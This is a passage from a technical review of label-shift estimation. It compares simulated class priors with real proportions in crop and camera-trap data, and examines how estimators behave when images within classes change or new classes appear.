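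The online version had higher divergence than MAPLS when the training data was less imbalanced. With a training ratio of 5, its divergence was 0.082 against 0.069 on the shuffled test at R = 50, and 0.076 against 0.065 on the Dirichlet test at α = 1. Lower divergence doesn't always bring higher accuracy. In the same Dirichlet test, FMAPLS had about half the divergence of MLLS (0.043 against 0.082), but both classified 68.0% of the images correctly, to within a tenth of a point.

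None of these tests uses an ordered test set. A forward test would be the hardest for a method that starts from equal class proportions, since the true test proportions would be close to the long-tailed training prior. The results therefore can't show whether FMAPLS avoids the accuracy loss that MAPLS had in forward order.

### Calibration changes the ranking too

The incremental method of Zhang and colleagues doesn't assume a Dirichlet prior. It first counts the confident predictions, then corrects the labels of the remaining images from most to least confident, adding each corrected label to the count. All of its tests use Dirichlet draws, but they also vary the calibration, which matters as much as the shift.

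These are the errors on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, with 2,500 validation images. Temperature scaling divides all the classifier's raw scores by the same number, while vector scaling adjusts each class's score separately.

| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLLS | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0041 |
| MLLS | 0.0141 | 0.0095 | 0.0009 |
| Incremental | 0.0126 | 0.0076 | 0.0008 |

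RLLS is the best of the three methods without calibration and the worst with vector scaling, although the test priors are the same. RLLS already uses the confusion matrix to correct for the classifier's typical mistakes, so recalibration improves it less.

Zhang and colleagues describe their incremental method as consistently better than MLLS under different calibrations. This is nearly true on CIFAR-10, where it had the lower error in 44 of 45 combinations of calibration, validation size and α. On MNIST it had the lower error in 30 of 45. These included all 27 combinations with the three more flexible calibrations, but only 3 of 9 with no calibration and none of the 9 with temperature scaling. The method uses only the top label after each correction, so they argue that it can work with weaker calibration than MLLS needs. The MNIST results don't support that argument, because the method lost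 to MLLS most often where calibration was weakest.

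## Do class proportions in deployment look like the simulated ones?

Class proportions in real collections can be far more uneven than in the usual simulations, and the same few classes tend to be the most common in different places. Some of the most detailed measurements come from farming. In *DirPA*, Reuss, Gikalo and Körner (2026) tested classifiers that identify a field's crop from a year of satellite readings. They pre-trained their network on fields in Austria and Germany, then measured class proportions in test sets from eight other countries.

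They used two measures. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all classes are the same size and close to 1 when one class has nearly everything. The Bhattacharyya distance between two priors p and q is −ln Σⱼ √(pⱼqⱼ), which is 0 when the priors are identical. They calculated this distance between each country's test set and a small training set with at most k examples of each crop, so the training set is balanced at k = 1.

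Neither measure is on the do-nothing scale, but we can compare the Gini coefficients with simulated priors. For a symmetric Dirichlet draw, the expected Gini coefficient is

((K − 1)/K) · Γ(α + ½) / (1.772 · Γ(α + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The fourth column of the table gives the α that matches each country.

| Country | Classes in test set | Gini coefficient | Matching α | Bhattacharyya distance, k = 1 |
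|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 133 | 0.939 | 0.04 | 0.880 |
| Slovenia | 105 | 0.928 | 0.05 | 0.866 |
| Estonia | 108 | 0.919 | 0.06 | 0.857 |
| Latvia | 105 | 0.910 | 0.07 | 0.736 |
| Slovakia | 107 | 0.904 | 0.07 | 0.773 |
| Portugal | 71 | 0.881 | 0.09 | 0.705 |
| Lithuania | 22 | 0.761 | 0.20 | 0.365 |
| Spain (Navarra) | 9 | 0.634 | 0.33 | 0.213 |

With many classes, a Dirichlet draw has an expected Gini coefficient of 0.50 at α = 1 and 0.18 at α = 10, so the class proportions in all eight countries are more uneven than in the settings that most label-shift papers use. Six of the countries also have a Bhattacharyya distance from a balanced prior above 0.69, the typical value for a draw with about a hundred classes at α = 0.1. At α = 1, the typical value is 0.12.

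Part of the difference between countries comes from how they list their crops. Lithuania and Spain have the lowest Gini coefficients and the shortest lists. A country that reports parsley separately gains a tiny class, which makes its proportions more uneven even though the fields are the same.

An earlier study by the same team gives enough detail for a figure on the do-nothing scale. Reuss, Gikalo and Körner (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, count 129 crop types in Estonia, with grassland making up 46% of the fields. Even if the other 128 types shared the rest equally, the do-nothing error against a balanced source would be

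129 × (0.46² + 0.54²/128) − 1 = 26.6

The expected value at α = 1 is about 1, and a long-tailed test at R = 100 gives about 1.4.

That severity depends on the balanced source that the researchers constructed. A classifier trained in one region and used in a neighbouring one may face a much smaller shift. Grassland makes up 41% of the fields in the German state of Lower Saxony and 43% in neighbouring North Rhine-Westphalia. Maize makes up roughly 13% and 10%, and winter wheat 8% and 9%. Training in Lower Saxony and testing in North Rhine-Westphalia would give these three crops weights of about 1.05, 0.8 and 1.1. The many rare crops could still have extreme weights.

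### Real class sizes don't follow the exponential curve

If Estonia's crops followed the exponential curve used in long-tailed tests, with a largest class of 46%, each class would be 0.54 times the size of the one before. The second class would have 25% of the fields and the third 13%. After about 19 classes, the curve would fall below one field out of Estonia's 175,906. Estonia has another 110 crop types beyond those, so its real tail is much flatter than the curve.

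The Gini coefficients show the same mismatch. With many classes, the curve has a Gini coefficient of 1 − 2/ln R + 2/(R − 1), or 0.59 at R = 100. Allowing for the number of classes, matching Spain's coefficient would require an R of about 130, and matching Lithuania's about 3,200. Portugal would require 17 million and Belgium more than 100 trillion, far more than the roughly 560,000 Belgian fields in the dataset.

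A Dirichlet distribution with a small α fits better, because it produces a few large classes and many tiny ones, but it still doesn't fit well. At the α that matches Estonia's Gini coefficient, a class with 46% or more of the fields appears in only about one draw in twenty.

### The same classes lead, and whole groups vanish

Neighbouring regions have similar class proportions, which independent draws from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution don't reproduce. Grassland is the largest class in Austria (51%) and in both German states. With the 226 crop types in the pre-training data, three independent draws would share a largest class only about once in 50,000 tries. The next largest classes are maize and wheat in both German states, and woodland and vineyards in Austria.

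Class shares in a Dirichlet draw are linked only because they must add up to 1. In the symmetric case, the correlation between any two shares is −1/(K − 1), or about −0.005 with 200 classes. This is unrealistic for wildlife photographs. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) describes images of 206 species from camera traps (motion-triggered cameras) at 414 locations in 12 countries. A camera in Africa won't photograph the Indonesian mountain weasel or any other species that lives only in Indonesia, so all of those classes will be missing together. Species that share a habitat will tend to appear together, which requires positive correlations that the symmetric Dirichlet distribution can't produce.

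Class proportions can also vary between locations within a single region. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019) covers 143 locations, all in the American Southwest, and reports an uneven mix of species from one location to another. Nobody filtered the 292,732 images before biologists sorted them, so the class proportions are those of a real workload. The proportions are approximate because up to 5% of the labels may be wrong, and this error could exceed a rare species' entire share of the images.

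*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real data, includes a version of iWildCam with separate cameras for training and testing. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes it as having 182 labels, including "no animal". Roughly half of all camera-trap images are empty. If that holds for this version, its do-nothing error against a balanced source is at least 45. A classifier trained on the real images would face a smaller shift, since about half of its training images would also be empty. Every image has a location number, so the shift between two cameras can be measured just by counting the labels at each.

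*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tests iWildCam once with its natural shift and once with an added Dirichlet label shift, using a parameter of 10. If 10 is the concentration parameter of a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, the largest of the 182 classes would typically have just over 1% of the images, making the test set less like a real camera's output than it was before the added shift.

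### Does the target prior stay fixed?

The simulations discussed so far mostly draw one π and keep it for the whole test set. In the WILDS version of iWildCam, the prior differs across the 48 test cameras because the animals and the share of empty images vary by location. Suppose one camera takes 900 photos, 20% of them empty, and another takes 100, 80% of them empty. Pooled, 26% of the photos are empty, which is close to the first camera's share and far from the second's. Correcting both cameras' predictions with the pooled estimate would help the first camera's and could harm the second's.

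The pooled prior also changes as the camera network grows. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) adds 819,120 unlabelled images from 3,215 more cameras, ten times as many as in the labelled data. There is no particular reason to expect a prior estimated on the original test cameras to hold for the new ones.

The crop data covers only 2021, so it can't show how proportions change over time. *WILDS* also notes that data may change in response to the classifier, as in fraud and malware detection, but leaves this out of its benchmark. If fraudsters give up a trick because the classifier catches it, the class proportions change.

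### Training on simulated priors and testing on real ones

Can simulated priors prepare a classifier for real proportions? The 2025 crop study by Reuss and colleagues tests this with a method called Dirichlet Prior Augmentation (DirPA). Its training sets have up to k examples of each crop, while its test set keeps Estonia's natural proportions. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training examples and calculate the network's raw score for each class.
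2. Draw a prior from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter α.
3. Add τ times the logarithm of each class's drawn share to that class's raw score.
4. Convert the scores to probabilities, calculate the loss and update the network.

At test time the network uses its scores unadjusted. Step 3 multiplies each class's probability by its drawn share to the power τ, so τ = 1 gives the usual score correction for a balanced source. The 2026 study most often selected τ = 10. At that setting, a class with half the share of another has its probability cut by a factor of 1,024 relative to the other's, far more than Bayes' rule calls for. The training examples don't follow the drawn prior either, so the network trains with random offsets to its scores rather than on data with a real label shift.

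These are the 2025 results for a network pre-trained on Latvian fields, with the standard cross-entropy loss. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is 0 for a program that always gives the same answer.

| Examples per crop, at most | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DirPA | Kappa, ordinary | Kappa, DirPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 30.8% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 36.0% | 49.1% | 0.29 | 0.34 |
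| 10 | 37.7% | 53.8% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 47.0% | 59.4% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 51.9% | 61.4% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 63.1% | 68.7% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| All available | 79.0% | 79.1% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The gains are large compared with the variation over five training runs. But always answering "grassland" would be right about 46% of the time, and the ordinary classifier needed 20 examples per crop to beat that, so much of the improvement in accuracy may come from predicting the common crops more often. DirPA lowered macro F1, which gives every crop equal weight. Reuss and colleagues consider this a necessary trade-off for better overall performance.

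They also say that the method needs no knowledge of the test proportions, but they tuned α and τ on 1,000 labelled fields from Estonia's validation data, which has roughly the same skew as the test set. Those labels alone would be enough to estimate the share of grassland with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A fair baseline would use the same 1,000 labels to estimate π and correct the ordinary classifier's scores. Neither crop study includes this baseline, and the 2026 study treats comparisons with test-time corrections as out of scope. The 2025 study also gives the number of classes in its test set as 95 in one place and 102 in another.

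The 2026 study extends the test to eight countries and includes at least one training example of every crop. Reuss and colleagues report a strong correlation between a country's class imbalance and its gain from DirPA. With cross-entropy loss and one example per crop, kappa rose by 30% to 53% in the three most uneven countries, but it also rose by 26% in Spain, the least uneven. Among the four countries in between, kappa rose by 3% or less in Lithuania and Latvia, stayed the same in Portugal and fell slightly in Slovakia.

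If DirPA worked because its priors resembled real ones, the best α should be smallest where the crops are most uneven, but the tuned values don't follow this pattern. In the same setting, the median choice was 0.1 in both Belgium and Spain, which are at opposite extremes of crop unevenness, and 5 in Slovakia. Across all settings, the median ranged from 0.01 to 5. The gains are real, but they don't show that Dirichlet draws model crop proportions well. The results fit better with Reuss and colleagues' own explanation that the random priors act as a regulariser and keep the network from overfitting a small training set.

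### Artificial or natural prevalence?

Quantification is the task of estimating the class proportions of a set, which does not necessarily require classifying each item well. Quantification researchers have argued about simulated priors for longer than label-shift researchers have. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) distinguishes the artificial-prevalence protocol, which removes or resamples test items to produce chosen class proportions, from the natural-prevalence protocol, which keeps the data's original proportions.

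*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) traces the artificial protocol to a 2005 paper by Forman and compares it to the Dirichlet shift of Lipton and colleagues. For two classes, the researcher sets the share of the positive class to each value on a grid, such as every whole percentage from 0% to 100%, and draws several test sets at each value. Forman's version also varied the training proportions. *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) calls the protocol the most widely used, and *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) still follows it, with ten test sets per value.

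A grid of class proportions quickly becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. With steps of 10%, it has 11 points for two classes and 66 for three, according to *QuaPy* (2021), which describes a software library for these tests. The same formula gives 92,378 points for ten classes and about 43 trillion for a hundred. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) instead draws the proportions uniformly from all possible priors, which is equivalent to using a symmetric Dirichlet with α = 1.

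Artificial prevalence lets researchers test methods under conditions that the methods may not have been exposed to before. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), the plan for a public quantification contest, adopts it to test methods on class proportions very different from those in training. Researchers can also generate as many test sets as they want, whereas *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* describes finding 1,000 or more separate natural datasets as nearly impossible.

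Critics object that many of the artificial proportions would hardly ever occur in practice. In the pneumonia clinic, for example, the true rate might range from 0.1% to a few per cent. Only 11 of the 101 values on the 1% grid are at or below 10%, so an average over the grid would mostly reflect accuracy at rates the clinic will never encounter.

With many classes, uniform draws don't cover the range of possible priors as intended either. At α = 1, the chance that a given class has more than a share s of the test set is (1 − s)^(K−1). With 129 classes, the chance that any class exceeds 46% is less than one in 10³⁰, so uniform sampling will practically never produce a prior like Estonia's. Nearly all the priors it produces are moderately uneven, with no dominant class.

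The artificial protocol is therefore a good stress test for problems with two or three classes. With a hundred classes, it needs several values of α, including some well below 0.1, to reach the proportions found in the crop data.

Natural tests, by contrast, are relevant to the places where the data was collected, but they may miss the conditions under which a method fails. Collections from many sites provide more natural priors. The 414 camera locations of iWildCam 2021 give 414 sets of class proportions, though nearby cameras aren't independent and some may have few images. The images also differ between cameras, so a poor score there can have causes other than label shift. To isolate label shift, one can resample a standard benchmark to match each site's class proportions, assigning the site's classes to the benchmark's at random. This preserves each site's class imbalance and missing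 classes while keeping p(x|y) fixed.

### How common are images of unknown classes?

Measuring a real OOD share is harder than measuring the proportions of known classes, because somebody has to look at the images. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* illustrates why unlabelled images alone aren't enough to determine this share. Suppose 40% of the test images belong to a new class. If we halve the share of every known class and count the removed images as part of the new class, its share becomes 70%, but the mixture of images is the same.

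The paper's real-data example uses a table of mobile phones in four price ranges, with 500 phones in each, and treats the most expensive range as new. Half of the phones in the other three ranges go into training, which leaves 750 known phones and 500 new ones for the test. The new class's 40% share of the test set therefore comes from how the researchers split the data and doesn't measure how common new classes are in practice.

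Camera traps provide a more natural figure for the OOD-to-ID ratio. About half of the images are empty, and these would all be OOD for a classifier that knew only animal species, so the ratio would be near 1. That is the highest ratio Ye and colleagues tested, where correction often did more harm than good on CIFAR-100. But empty images are easy to anticipate, so iWildCam gives them their own label. Their frequency doesn't show how often a camera photographs a species missing from the list of classes.

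The ratio of out-of-distribution to in-distribution data seems to be far lower when the new classes are rare ones that the training set happened to miss. In the 2025 study of Estonian crops, seven of the test classes had no examples in the full training set, which held 60% of all fields. If the split was random, these crops must be very rare, since a crop with five fields would have only a 1% chance of being absent from the training set. Even with five test fields each, the seven classes would make up about 0.1% of the test set, a tenth of the lowest ratio that Ye and colleagues simulated.

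The shares in these examples differ by a factor of about a thousand, and each depends on how someone drew up the class list. Data cleaning can hide the share altogether. Reuss and colleagues removed the class "not known or other", which covered everything that wasn't a farm field, from the Spanish crop data before their tests. A classifier used on the unfiltered records would encounter those entries.

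## What happens when the images within a class change too?

When class proportions change in practice, the images within each class often change as well. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out that during the COVID-19 epidemic the share of positive cases changed along with treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. A typical scan of an infected patient may therefore have changed, which would violate the label shift assumption that the distribution of images within each class stays fixed.

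Simulated tests exclude changes in the images within a class, because a benchmark has only one pool of images for each class. The held-back source images used for the confusion matrix usually come from the same collection. Every test set therefore satisfies the assumption in BBSE and MLLS that p(x|y) is fixed, and adding more Dirichlet draws does not test that assumption any further.

It makes sense to test methods on simulated label shift first. A method that fails even when its assumption holds can be rejected without a harder test, and simulated shifts have exposed such failures, including BBSE's enormous errors after long-tailed training. Changing only the class proportions also makes the results easier to interpret. If the camera changed too and the error rose, we couldn't tell which change was responsible. The problem arises only when people treat a low simulated error as evidence about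 a deployment where nobody has checked whether the images within each class have changed.

### A new scanner can look like a healthier population

The pneumonia clinic shows what goes wrong. Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia in both the source and the target, so every true weight is 1. On source images the classifier catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. The clinic then buys a new scanner, and on its images the classifier catches only 70% of cases. It now flags

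0.70 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.18

or 18% of patients, down from 22%. BBSE still uses the old recall because, as *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) notes, the confusion matrix depends only on the source distribution. It solves 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.18 and gets π = 15.3%. More patients would only make the clinic surer of the wrong answer.

Correcting the scores then makes the classifier worse. The estimated weights are 0.76 for pneumonia and 1.06 for healthy, so a patient with a pneumonia score of 55% gets a corrected score of 47% and is classified as healthy. The classifier was already missing more cases than before, and the correction makes it miss even more.

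If recall changes from a to a′ while the false-alarm rate f stays the same, BBSE's estimate is the true share multiplied by (a′ − f)/(a − f), which is 0.76 here. If pneumonia rose from 20% to 26%, BBSE would therefore still estimate 20%, and the clinic would miss the increase.

A rise in false alarms distorts BBSE's estimate more when the disease is rare. Suppose 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, recall stays at 90%, and the false-alarm rate doubles from 5% to 10%. BBSE then estimates that 6% have pneumonia, about sixty times the true share.

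The share of flagged patients alone can't show whether the disease or the scanner changed, but the full scores allow a partial check. Under label shift, the target scores must be a mixture of the healthy and pneumonia scores from the source. If 3% of healthy X-rays and 8% of pneumonia X-rays in the source scored between 0.4 and 0.6, then any mixture has between 3% and 8% in that range. If 15% of a large target set falls there, the images have changed. Passing the check doesn't rule out such a change, because altered images can also produce scores that look like a valid mixture.

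The images within a class can also change because the mix of patients with the disease changes. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of cases in younger patients and 80% in older ones. If the share of older patients among the cases rises from 50% to 80%, recall falls from 87.5% to 83%, even though pneumonia at a given age still looks the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) covers this case by assuming that the distribution of images stays the same among patients who share both the same diagnosis and a recorded feature such as age, while the rate of illness at each age may change. This helps when the mix of ages changes, but not when the scanner does, unless the clinic has labelled images from the new scanner.

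*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts that combine covariate and label shift, and extends the expectation-maximisation algorithm behind MLLS to them. Experimental work has lagged behind this theory. For example, the 2026 estimator of Zhang and colleagues still assumes a fixed p(x|y).

### Changing the domain along with the proportions

RLSbench is a large benchmark that allows the images within a class to change. Garg and colleagues built 56 source-target pairs from 14 existing datasets, 11 of them image datasets. In most pairs the images change, for instance from one hospital's tissue slides to another's or from photographs to sketches. One pair per dataset uses held-out source data as the target, which provides an ordinary label-shift test for comparison.

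Each target either kept its original class proportions or had new ones drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a setting of 0.5, 1, 3 or 10. With two random seeds, this gives 560 combinations. These settings aren't equivalent to α in the symmetric tests, because the published formula multiplies the target's original class proportions by the setting. The Dirichlet parameters therefore add up to the setting, whereas in a symmetric test they add up to α times the number of classes. Taken literally, a setting of 10 on ten equally common classes is as severe as α = 1 in a symmetric test, with an expected do-nothing error of 0.82. A setting of 0.5 has an expected error of 6 there.

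The benchmark covers 13 domain adaptation methods, most of which train or adjust a classifier using unlabelled target images. With little or no label shift, they often beat a classifier trained only on the source. At 0.5, all except Noisy Student often did worse than that classifier.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections. During training, they balanced the classes, using the classifier's own predictions as labels for the target images. After training, they estimated the target prior with RLLS and used it to correct the classifier's scores. Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large label shifts and changed it by less than half a point when the class proportions hadn't shifted.

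Score correction alone gives less encouraging results. This table shows accuracy, averaged over all severities, for a source-only classifier and for FixMatch, which also trains on target images and treats its confident predictions as labels.

| Dataset | Change in the images | Source-only | Source-only, corrected | FixMatch | FixMatch, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | frost, pixelation, saturation, a newly collected set | 89.1% | 89.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% |
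| CIFAR-100 | fog, blur, contrast, spatter | 76.7% | 77.5% | 79.0% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon | other hospitals | 77.0% | 77.9% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| FMoW | satellite images from later years | 69.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| Entity13 | other subtypes of each class, a newly collected set | 80.1% | 80.9% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| OfficeHome | product photos to art, clip art and other photos | 59.4% | 57.9% | 65.5% | 64.9% |
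| DomainNet | photos to paintings, sketches and clip art | 50.5% | 48.2% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Visda | computer renderings to photos | 53.4% | 52.1% | 72.0% | 72.5% |

Correction lowered the source-only classifier's accuracy on the last three datasets in the table, where the style of the images changes most. It raised accuracy on the other five and on the three image datasets not shown. Across all 11, average accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.0%.

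We would expect this from the clinic example, since the source confusion matrix is least accurate where the classifier's error rates have changed most. But we can't tell from the table whether this inaccuracy is the cause, because the classifier is also weakest on those three datasets, which makes any estimate of the prior less reliable, and the averages have no error bars.

With correction, FixMatch lost only about half a point on OfficeHome and DomainNet and gained half a point on Visda. Adapting the classifier to the new images before estimating the prior therefore seems better. Garg and colleagues also found that RLLS generally gave better estimates on image data with an adapted classifier.

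The benchmark doesn't show how much change in the images a method can tolerate. Its formal definition limits the distance between the source and target versions of p(x|y), but Garg and colleagues say this distance is hard to verify with a finite number of images. They call the behaviour of label-shift estimators under such changes an open mathematical problem.

### Corrupted images and one very common class

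In *ODS*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2023) changed both the images and the class proportions in test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network on unlabelled test images as they arrive. They used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, 5. These datasets apply 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to the standard test images. They also made one or more classes γ times as common as the others, with γ = 2, 5 or 10.

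A timing test on CIFAR-10 at γ = 10 used 1,900 images, which fits 1,000 images of one class and 100 of each of the other nine. That class would then have 53% of the images, for a do-nothing error of about 2.0, more than the 1.54 of a long-tailed test at R = 100. At γ = 2 it would have 18%, for an error of only 0.07. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Method | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
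| No adaptation | 56.4% | 56.1% | 55.8% |
| New batch statistics | 78.3% | 71.8% | 60.7% |
| CoTTA | 81.8% | 73.6% | 60.6% |
| NOTE | 78.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| ODS | 81.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |

The second row shows the results of a simple method that normalises a network's features using averages recalculated from each batch of 64 test images. It raises accuracy by 22 points at γ = 2 but only 5 at γ = 10. When half of the batch shows the same class, the averages presumably reflect that class as well as the corruption. The unadapted network's accuracy hardly changes, so the smaller gain comes from the adaptation and would not show up in a corruption test with balanced classes.

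NOTE loses much less because it is designed for streams in which the mix of classes is uneven over time. ODS, which is combined with NOTE in this table, also estimates the class proportions and uses them to adjust the predictions. The corrupted images break BBSE's assumption, so Zhou and colleagues don't rely on BBSE alone. They assume instead that the network can learn features in which each class still looks the same, and they give images with similar features similar labels before counting the classes.

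At γ = 10, the class proportions estimated by ODS had an average KL divergence of 0.066 from the true ones, compared with 0.135 for NOTE. Guessing equal proportions would give a divergence of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the direction in which it is calculated. ODS therefore recovered most of the label shift despite severe corruption, although the results don't include MLLS or a closed-set estimator with recalibration.

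On CIFAR-100, ODS scored between 55.8% and 56.9%, and the simple batch method stayed near 52.8% at every γ. If only one of the hundred classes was ten times as common as each of the others, it made up about 9% of the images, which may explain why the batch method's score didn't drop.

A researcher can easily extend a label-shift test by drawing a test set from CIFAR-10, then taking the corrupted copies of the same images from CIFAR-10-C. Both sets have the same prior and the same original photos, so any difference in an estimator's error comes from the corruption. She can repeat the comparison at several levels of corruption without retraining the classifier.

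### Why the OOD share needs an extra assumption

In a closed-set problem, labelled source images show what every class looks like. The class proportions are then uniquely determined as long as the class distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution equals a weighted combination of the others. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states this condition. The OOD class has no labelled source images, so we don't know its share or what it looks like.

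In the earlier example, moving half of each known class's images into the new class raised the new class's share from 40% to 70% without changing the overall mixture. The proof in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* generalizes this to any fraction. If each known class keeps a fraction ρ of its share, the new class's share changes from s to 1 − ρ(1 − s). The data are therefore consistent with every OOD share from the true one up to 100%.

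The necessary condition from Garg and colleagues (2022), that some region is free of the new class and still separates the known ones, isn't sufficient. Suppose, for example, that a shelter knows only dogs and cats, and every photo is one of five types.

| Type of photo | Share of dog photos | Share of cat photos | Share of target photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 21% |
| B | 30% | 15% | 15% |
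| C | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| D | 5% | 50% | 21% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 28% |

The target could contain 40% dogs, 20% cats and 40% new animals. Dogs and cats would then account for all photos of types A and B, and new animals for the rest. It could also contain equal numbers of dogs, cats and new animals, with dogs and cats accounting for all photos of types B and C. Both explanations satisfy the necessary condition and match the last column exactly, so we can't tell which is right from unlabelled photos, however many we collect.

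One more type of photo, F, could reveal the share of dogs in the target if it occurs only in the dog class. If F makes up 20% of dog photos and 6% of the target, then 30% of the target must be dogs. Garg and colleagues use the term strong positivity for the condition that every known class has a type of photo found in no other class. Their other sufficient condition, separability, rules out any overlap between the known classes and the new class.

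The PULSE estimator looks for such images among the classifier's most confident predictions. If nearly all photos with a very high dog score are of dogs, they can serve as type F. If some hedgehogs also get a very high dog score, PULSE will overestimate how common dogs are.

On CIFAR-10, where the new class made up 22% of the target, PULSE's estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-100 it was off by 7.8 points, while a simpler classifier that separates source from target images was off by 4.6, although Garg and colleagues describe PULSE as consistently better than the alternatives. They also kept p(x|y) fixed for the known classes in these tests, and left experiments where the images within a class change to future work.

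### A density-ratio model

*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* objects that separability conditions are hard to enforce in practice and fail even for normal distributions, which overlap everywhere. It assumes a particular relationship between the classes instead:

fₖ(x) = f₀(x) · exp(αₖ + βₖ·φ(x))

Here f₀ is the distribution of one known class and can have any shape; fₖ is the distribution of any other class, including the new one; and φ(x) is a list of features chosen in advance. For images, the features could come from a pre-trained network. The numbers αₖ and βₖ are estimated from the data and are unrelated to the Dirichlet α.

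The formula makes the logarithm of fₖ/f₀ a linear function of the features. With a single feature, two normal distributions with the same spread fit this, since the logarithm of their ratio is a straight line. If we move some images of a known class into the new class, as in the proof above, the new class becomes a mixture of two normal distributions, and the logarithm of its ratio to f₀ is no longer a straight line. The model rules out this mixture, so the OOD share can be determined even when the classes overlap. The proof also requires the new class to be present and all classes to have different values of β.

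The method can fail when a real OOD class is a mixture. If the shelter receives both hedgehog photos and scanned vet bills, each group may fit the formula separately, but the two combined may not. A richer set of features may help, but the method's confidence intervals are valid only if the model is correct.

### New classes and altered images

A photo can differ from the training data because it shows a new kind of animal, because the camera has changed, or both. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) sorts images this way:

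| | Same style as in training | Altered style |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | a cat from the usual camera | a blurred cat |
| New class | a hedgehog from the usual camera | a blurred hedgehog |

The terms are confusing because some researchers call both changes "out-of-distribution". *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training* calls corrupted images of known classes "weak OOD" and images of new classes "strong OOD". Estimating class proportions requires separating the two, because a blurred image of a cat still counts toward the cat class, while an image from a new class, such as hedgehogs, counts toward the OOD share.

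Suppose 900 of 1,000 photos show known animals and 100 show new ones. A detector catches 90% of the new animals and wrongly flags 5% of the known ones, so it flags 135 photos. Correcting for those error rates gives the right OOD share, 10%. Then a dirty lens blurs 300 of the photos of known animals, and the detector flags 30% of the blurred photos. It now flags 210 photos in total, and the same correction gives an OOD share of 19%, although the number of new animals hasn't changed.

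Some OOD datasets change both the classes and the style of the images. Wang and colleagues give the example of testing an ImageNet classifier on Places. A detector that does well there may be reacting to either change. To separate the two, they use the Semantic Shift Benchmark for new classes, and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which contain altered images of known classes, for changes in style. They consider CIFAR poorly suited to defining new classes because it has no explicit hierarchy of categories.

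A detector's results can also depend heavily on the choice of OOD images. Outlier Exposure, which trains a detector on extra OOD images, was nearly perfect on the usual small benchmarks but did poorly on larger ones. Wang and colleagues attribute much of its success on the small benchmarks to overlap between the OOD images used for training and those used for testing.

Any reference set of OOD images carries a similar risk, because the unknown images in a deployment may differ from it and may also change over time. Suppose a detector gives known animals an average ID score of 0.9, hedgehogs 0.2 and vet bills 0.6. A reference set of 80% hedgehogs and 20% vet bills then averages 0.28. If the unknown images in the deployment later become 20% hedgehogs and 80% vet bills, their average is 0.52. If the true OOD share is 10%, a correction that still uses 0.28 would estimate that share at only about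 6%.

Work on test-time adaptation now often deals with new classes and altered images together. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses separate training objectives for classifying altered images of known classes and for rejecting images of new classes. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) compare four methods on corrupted images and say that researchers have paid too little attention to how well such methods detect unknown classes.

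Studies can still overlook changes in the proportions of known classes. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) lists two types of shift that may occur in use, a change of style and the arrival of new classes. A method tested only on those two could fail when one known class becomes very common, as the batch method did on CIFAR-10-C.
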